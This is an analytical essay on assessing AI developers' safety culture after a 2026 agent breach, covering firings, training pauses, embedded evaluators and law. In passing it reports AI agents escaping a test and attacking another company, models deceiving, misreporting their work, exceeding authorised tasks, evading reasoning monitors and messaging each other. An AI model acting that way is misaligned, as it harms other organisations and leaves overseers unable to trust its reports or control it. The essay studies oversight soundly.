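Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the investigation of the breach. All three describe what the company told them, in accounts collected by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

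| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Investigated the breach, and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
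| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She opened an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked for its removal |

On 8 October the fired safety researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside ones. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

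OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published details, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing.

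Either side could be right. AI companies have secrets worth stealing, and an employee who works on safety can mishandle them like anyone else. Korbak had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company had tolerated his criticism until then. But the company removed METR's main contact five weeks after METR's report came out, and an employer that wanted to punish people for talking to investigators would also accuse them of mishandling information.

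The usual tests for retaliation would help show whether the dismissals were retaliatory, but to apply them outsiders would need to know whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs, when and why the internal investigation started, and whether executives had approved the contacts, as the letter states. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep employment matters private. But it could give the three the reasons for their dismissal in writing without publishing them, and Balesni has publicly invited it to do so.

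Whatever the reasons, the dismissals may have frightened other staff. People at OpenAI know that two colleagues who helped investigate the breach lost their jobs, and most presumably don't know why. The NRC treats nuclear workers' fear of retaliation for raising safety concerns as a safety problem, even when the fear is unfounded.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the agreement is not evidence either way. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear and generous rules would be better evidence, and how the careers of people who use them later go would be better still. One of the fears held by the three researchers has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI named METR among its first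 embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee.

### David Robinson's resignation

In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. After the three dismissals, he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

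The safety employee who quit OpenAI says the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objects to its policy of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He would prefer AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's error from causing a disaster.

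OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to.

The events of early July fit Robinson's description. OpenAI found a serious intrusion, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing within two days, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. His view is also credible because he saw much of the evidence the company used to make release decisions, and nobody disputes why he left.

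But part of his argument is a disagreement about strategy. Someone could sincerely believe that releasing models early, while their faults are still manageable, is the safest way to learn about them. He also criticises the rest of the industry, so his resignation does not show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. People who stay at a company because they think it is careful seldom write essays about it. An outsider would learn most from knowing how often safety staff asked for more time on the 12 launches he worked on, and how often they got it.

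### The published report and the training pauses

OpenAI's technical report contains facts that embarrass the company, including the June alert, which outsiders might never have learnt of otherwise. A company that only wanted to look safe would have been tempted to leave the alert out. But OpenAI had to publish something, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had its own evidence, and lawmakers were asking questions. Too many employees also knew about the alerts for OpenAI to hide them safely.

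The report also gives little detail on how people made decisions. The critique *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises it for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. When members of Congress asked for more, OpenAI pointed them to its conference presentation, its blog post and the published reports, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office. In late September, a separate group of engineers and researchers described further behaviour by the agents, including attempts to send messages to Anthropic's Claude.

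Pausing training was a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than producing a report. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in August that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run. Altman said this was because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work, which it says delayed its research at significant cost.

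In September, OpenAI's new safeguards failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review then found earlier cases that nobody had detected, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. By mid-November, it had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

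The second pause counts in OpenAI's favour because the company disclosed the failure and stopped work while competing closely with Anthropic. But it also means that OpenAI had resumed training before its safeguards were ready, much as it had resumed testing too early on 7 July. The dates of the pauses, the work that continued during them and the conditions for ending them would show how much OpenAI gave up. It would be especially useful to know whether OpenAI had written the conditions down before the pause or decided on them when it wanted to resume.

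### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

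This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. Researchers raised a concern and OpenAI put it ahead of a release date, the opposite of what the two employees described in their emails. No regulator seems to have ordered the decision.

The ratio here is surely lower than in the invented example near the beginning, where a halted launch was ten times as likely at an organisation with a real safety culture as at one without. After the summer's events, another incident could have been disastrous for OpenAI's business, so even a company indifferent to safety might have held the model back. The sacrifice was also limited, because customers had plenty of other new OpenAI products to buy. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that two smaller GPT-6 models had followed the week before.

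OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after scrapping GPT-6.1. In the test results OpenAI published in its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

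The two faults may differ in degree. To take invented figures, if GPT-6.1 concealed problems in 12% of tests, GPT-6.2 in 4% and GPT-6 in 3%, then OpenAI applied a standard and GPT-6.2 met it. If GPT-6.1's figure was instead 5%, OpenAI may simply have been more willing to release a model in November than in September. Results for all three models on the same test, along with the limit OpenAI had set beforehand, would show which explanation is right.

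### New rules for monitoring

OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve its restart.

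The 30-minute rule directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas NASA's managers effectively asked engineers to prove that Columbia was unsafe. The rule could be expensive, since every unresolved false alarm interrupts costly work.

Any company in OpenAI's position would have announced new rules, though, so outsiders need to know how staff apply them. Suppose the monitors raise 60 serious alerts in three months, and staff show within half an hour that 40 are false. The company should then have paused work 20 times. The rule would be real if the company's log showed 18 pauses, but with only three it would be a case of decoupling, a policy kept mainly for outsiders to see.

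This kind of monitoring works only if the model's reasoning remains readable. Senator Blumenthal's office wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor and more inclined to evade monitoring, and asked why the company had released it only weeks after the breach. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that GPT-6.2 is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. The difficulty of monitoring these models was also one of the dismissed researchers' main concerns, and Korbak believes he lost his job for raising it.

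OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results, which weaken its case. It says it invests heavily in keeping models monitorable and that the whole industry would have to commit to this. But it has made reading models' reasoning central to its safeguards while releasing models whose reasoning is less reliable for that purpose. Giving up some capability to reverse this trend would be credible evidence of its commitment to safety.

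### How far the evidence should move an outsider

The probabilities below are rough guesses. Others would choose different ones, but writing them down shows where people disagree. A "real" safety culture here means that when safety and the schedule conflict in OpenAI's research and testing, safety usually takes priority.

| Evidence | Period it concerns | Probability if real | Probability if only stated | Likelihood ratio |
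|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in May and June did not stop the tests | Before the breach | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A newspaper reports that executives put the release date first | Before the breach | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Outside investigation, limited to the agents' behaviour | Since | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Technical report that admits missed warnings | Since | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Training pauses | Since | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
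| New monitoring rules | Since | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra not released | Since | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Three dismissals without published particulars | Since | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Robinson's resignation | Since | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Someone who put a 50% chance on OpenAI's safety culture before the breach being real, rather than only stated, would lower that to about 12%. The same person might start at 20% for the period since the breach, because the shock may have changed the company. Applying all the later likelihood ratios raises that to 32%.

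Counting the report, the pauses and the monitoring rules separately overstates the improvement. All three were responses to the same public pressure, and a company that was ready to take one of these steps would probably have taken the others. If they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.6, the estimate stays at about 19%.

A few missing facts about the dismissals could change the estimate most. If colleagues turned out to have shared the same kind of material with METR and kept their jobs, the ratio for the dismissals might fall to 0.1 and the estimate to about 5%. If OpenAI showed an independent reviewer that all three had done something any careful employer would dismiss them for, the ratio would be close to 1 and the estimate would rise to 32%.

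## What outsiders would need to judge an AI developer

Most of the facts that could settle an outsider's doubts about OpenAI are inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators in. Laws in Europe and California also protect some people who raise concerns and require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will soon require reporting too. Even so, no outsider can yet do at an AI developer what the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

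### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give employee-level access to METR, one of the two organisations that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

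Anthropic can't veto what the evaluator METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions as far as they can.

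Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and it decides which tier each evaluator gets. METR is in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience to draw on, and that a team of six cannot audit a leading AI company. More staff would help, but the main difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can stop the bank from growing, as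 the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo, while METR can only publish.

Redactions can also remove some of the most important findings from METR's reports. In November, METR reported that AI was probably responsible for most of a large recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as adding that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers of such a report can see what METR concluded, but they can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions from the evidence.

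### Why METR accepted a conclusion it thought poorly supported

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks its models had posed from February to July. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

METR published its review of that conclusion on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

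These judgements are compatible. A model may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is not capable enough, because it would not try to, or because the company would catch it in time. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. If a model is not capable enough, you can be fairly sure it won't cause a catastrophe without knowing what it would try to do.

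METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's safety culture. Alignment training and safeguards depend on how careful the company is, but limits on what a model can do don't, and the next model may not have them. The report is also weak evidence if its methods would have missed a higher risk. Suppose such reports would find the risk low in 95% of cases where it was low and in 80% of cases where it wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the risk was low should then raise that to only 54% after reading the report.

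METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the published report would have thought too highly of it. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic's decision to show METR the unflattering examples also counts somewhat in its favour.

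### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. The agreements that the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
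| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

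OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the reports, but Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do not allow it to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask for a delay. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but much harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision.

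The limits on talking to staff matter more for judging culture. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. An employee with a complaint about a manager would have good reason to stay silent.

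At Millstone, by contrast, the overseer had to pass an employee's concern on to the regulator if the employee would not.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. It is not paying Transluce, which will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused. That list could be as useful as the findings. For example, if OpenAI granted 18 requests and refused two, and both refusals concerned decisions to release a model, outsiders would know to examine those decisions next. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits publicly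 as essential.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI answers that such assessments have no set standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

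No regulator made OpenAI sign these particular agreements, and thezvi thinks it chose good assessors. But the gap between the promise in September and the terms in November counts against the company, as a small example of its actions differing from its stated priorities. A second, longer study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, will show whether OpenAI meant the pilots as a first step. It is supposed to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

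### Models first, culture hardly at all

None of these evaluations has safety culture as its stated subject. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, since it covers the company's practices and incidents. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

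Some of the technical work could still produce evidence about priorities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and in October the two organisations reported several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Nobody has published a list of the weaknesses found in both exercises with the date on which each was fixed. Such a list would show what happened when repairs competed with other work.

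An evaluator who is good at finding faults in models may be bad at finding out whether staff are afraid to raise concerns. A team assessing an AI developer would need machine learning researchers and people who have looked for that fear before, like the Millstone veterans on the NRC's team at Davis-Besse.

A court may learn more about a company's safety culture than any assessor, because a state that sues can demand internal emails and question executives under oath, whether or not the company agrees. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the suit). OpenAI will contest these accusations. The drawback of relying on lawsuits is that they take years, and a settlement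 could keep most of the evidence private.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most explicit rules on culture. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

The code asks signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one:

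- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that do not reward excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who take concerns about these risks to the authorities.

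The list is sensible, and its fourth item avoids the mistake of treating a low number of reports as good news. But the items are examples rather than minimum standards, and the developer supplies most of the evidence. A staff survey taken while the employer's reputation is at stake has the same weakness as the Davis-Besse survey.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than METR's, but they are designed mainly for examining documents and models, not for interviewing a random sample of employees.

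California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

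The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A loss of control that hurts nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and it did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer whose agents broke into another company during a hacking test could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

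SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on more general laws. For the employees SB 53 covers, the burden of proof shifts to the employer much as it does for nuclear workers.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, update them monthly on what has happened, and inform the company's directors quarterly. These duties create dated records, which would help an assessor who was allowed to read them.

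New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office to oversee them within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on New York's general labour law. Both state laws could also lose much of their force. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law on AI. Thezvi was not convinced that the bill would be better than no federal law.

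At the federal level there is only a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which leading developers made in September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements. But a developer can keep this promise by choosing an evaluator and having it study one subject for six weeks. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals in October show the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves.

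### An assessment after a serious incident

Imagine a developer with 3,000 employees whose agents escaped from a test and damaged another company's systems. The developer says it has learnt its lesson and wants to resume testing. About 200 of its staff work on testing, security and decisions to release models. An outside team could assess the developer in five steps, using methods that have worked elsewhere.

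**1. Assessors interview staff at random.** They draw names from the full staff list without telling managers whom they have chosen. Using the NRC's proportions, they would interview 40 of the 200 people closest to the incident and 280 of the rest. That is more interviews than the panel on Boeing managed in 11 weeks, but it should still be possible. They ask about specific events rather than opinions, such as the last time someone stopped a test and what the manager did next. They also contact everyone who left the 200-person group in the past two years, and the company releases those people from any agreement that would stop them answering.

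The assessors publish totals, for example that 11 of the 40 knew of a warning that managers had overruled. They do not need the company to confirm each story first.

**2. Assessors read the records of past decisions.** This is easier at an AI developer than at a refinery, because so much of the work leaves time-stamped messages, alerts and test logs. The assessors collect every request from the past two years for more testing time or stronger safeguards, and count how many of them managers granted. Most of those requests will be unrelated to the incident, so the company is not judged on the incident alone.

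Assessors can also reduce hindsight bias. Suppose three alerts came before the escape. The assessors mix them with 30 others from the same months, remove everything that reveals what happened next, and ask outside engineers which alerts justified stopping work. If the engineers pick out the three, the staff should have seen the danger, but if they choose no better than chance, the failure looks more like bad luck or bad alerts.

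Assessors can have too much material to read. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Assessors could let AI search for relevant messages, but they should also read a random sample themselves to find out what the AI misses.

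**3. Assessors need to know what happened to people who raised concerns.** The company lists everyone who raised a serious concern in the past three years, and the assessors add any names that came up in interviews. They compare these people's later careers with those of colleagues in similar jobs. At AI companies the comparison should include share grants, which can be worth more than a salary and which a manager can reduce without formal punishment. The assessors should also look at any dismissal since the incident and the evidence behind it.

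The company publishes its conditions for resuming work at the start of the pause, before it knows whether it can meet them. One condition might be that monitoring covers every test in which agents can use tools. Another might be that an outside team tries to get an agent out of the test environment and fails.

The assessors can also test staff directly by triggering 20 realistic alerts at unannounced times and recording whether the people on duty pause the work. Staff who mishandle one alert in five would have only about a 1% chance of getting all 20 right. Staff who mishandle one in twenty would have a 36% chance, so a perfect score is strong evidence against frequent mistakes but not against occasional lapses. Work then resumes in stages, starting with small tests.

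**5. Repeat visits.** The assessors return every six months for at least two years, draw a new random sample each time, and make at least one visit unannounced. The last visit should come well after the company has stopped reporting to anybody, because companies under corporate monitors improved and then got worse again once the monitors left.

With the developer's full consent, a team could do all of this today. Without it, much of the plan needs new powers:

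| Step | Possible today | Needs a new power |
|---|---|---|
| Random interviews | If the developer gives up choosing or approving the interviewees | Interviewing staff when the developer objects |
| Decision records | If the developer agrees; a court or the European Commission can also demand some documents | Routine access for assessors, without a lawsuit or a formal investigation |
| Treatment of concerns | If the developer opens its personnel files; California already requires an anonymous channel | A duty to show the results to a regulator every year |
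| Conditions for resuming | Any developer can publish its own | Someone outside who can keep training or testing stopped until the developer meets them |
| Repeated checks | By contract, for as long as the developer wants them | An order that continues after the developer loses interest |

If a developer volunteered for the whole plan, that would be evidence that its safety culture is real, because random interviews are much riskier for a company that ignored its staff's warnings than for one whose staff have little to complain about. Agreeing to a study of the company's models is weaker evidence because it carries much less of that risk.

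### What nuclear plants have that AI developers lack

The plan borrows heavily from the NRC, which had the power to keep the Davis-Besse reactor shut. FirstEnergy had a strong reason to hand over an unflattering survey, because it could not earn money from the reactor until the NRC was satisfied. No American agency issues a licence to train or run AI models, so a developer that finds an assessment uncomfortable can end it. The European Commission's power over access to the EU market is a partial substitute for licensing. Large customers and insurers could also insist on an assessment, but they would have to be willing to stop doing business with a developer that refused.

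AI developers also have too little history for anyone to check whether a good assessment predicts safe conduct. Morrow and colleagues could compare survey scores with shutdowns at 63 nuclear sites, while the Future of Life Institute grades only nine AI companies. With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the strongest one between survey scores and shutdowns in the nuclear study was 0.37. A survey of AI companies that worked as well as the nuclear one would therefore probably not show a statistically significant link to safe conduct.

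Researchers can compare dozens of teams within companies instead of the companies themselves. They can also use smaller events, which AI developers produce in large numbers. Unlike a refinery, which can't stage explosions to test its staff, an AI developer can stage a hundred AI escape attempts in a month and count how many its staff catch. It also helps if the same evaluator assesses several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

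Findings about a company's safety culture go out of date sooner when the company grows fast. If its staff grows by 80% in a year and nobody leaves, 44% of the people there at the end of the year are new. They never saw how managers treated the last person who objected, and they will learn the company's habits from what happens after they join. ONR's standard of a thorough self-assessment every five years suits a power station where people stay for decades, but an AI developer would need one at least every year.

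Commercial secrecy limits what assessors can publish about models, but it is a weaker excuse for hiding evidence about culture. The details of a training run might be valuable to a competitor, who would learn almost nothing from reading that managers granted 14 of 20 requests for more testing time, or that a fifth of the security team feared retaliation. A developer that redacts such figures is probably protecting its reputation.

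Competition makes safety sacrifices harder for AI developers to make, but also easier for outsiders to interpret. A power company doesn't lose its customers to a faster rival because it shut a reactor for a week, whereas an AI developer that pauses may fall behind permanently. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. In a reply reprinted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's filters against biological misuse block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own laxer rules to Anthropic's customers. If that is accurate, Anthropic is losing business because of the filters, and a company that cared only about sales would have loosened them.

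Assessors' dependence on developers is the hardest of these problems to solve voluntarily. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need developers' money, but it does need access to their models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. A developer could respond to a harsh report by inviting a different assessor next time. METR's October review of Anthropic suggests that this risk has not made it timid, but a newer or smaller evaluator might be more reluctant to criticise. Goodfire is in a more awkward position. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

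A regulator could remove most of this pressure by choosing the assessor from an approved list, charging the developer a fee and receiving the full report at the same time as the developer. The NRC had two of these protections at Millstone in 1996, where it approved the overseer and received the overseer's reports without delay.

### Whether to judge culture at all

Some people would rather focus on technical rules than on safety culture. A regulator can check whether a developer monitors every test, isolates its agents from the internet and protects its model weights, and can fine a company that doesn't. Safety culture is vaguer, and scholars still disagree about how to measure it. A company can hold workshops and run surveys for years while leaving its agents connected to the internet, and a regulator that praises the workshops may fail to check the network settings.

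If a rule simply orders a company to have a healthy culture, no court could say when the company had broken it. Regulators should check specific safeguards first. If a regulator could afford only one new inspector, that person should check whether monitoring covers every dangerous test, because a gap there led to the Hugging Face breach.

Technical rules depend on the people who apply them. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June 2026, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. xAI, Google and OpenAI each interpreted their own frameworks in the way that allowed a release. David Robinson, who wrote safety reports at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that people need to look deeper than specific rules and laws. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that a company determined to get around a rule will find a way. Rules also tend to cover the last accident,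 and few people writing rules in 2025 would have thought to ban agents from leaving each other messages on an internal service.

A regulator can avoid most of the vagueness by requiring evidence about a developer's safety culture rather than requiring the culture itself. It can make the developer log requests for more testing, let inspectors interview anyone they choose, and report what happened to people who raised concerns. A court can easily decide whether a company has done these things. Outsiders would still have to use judgement to infer the company's priorities from the evidence, but they could at least do so for themselves.
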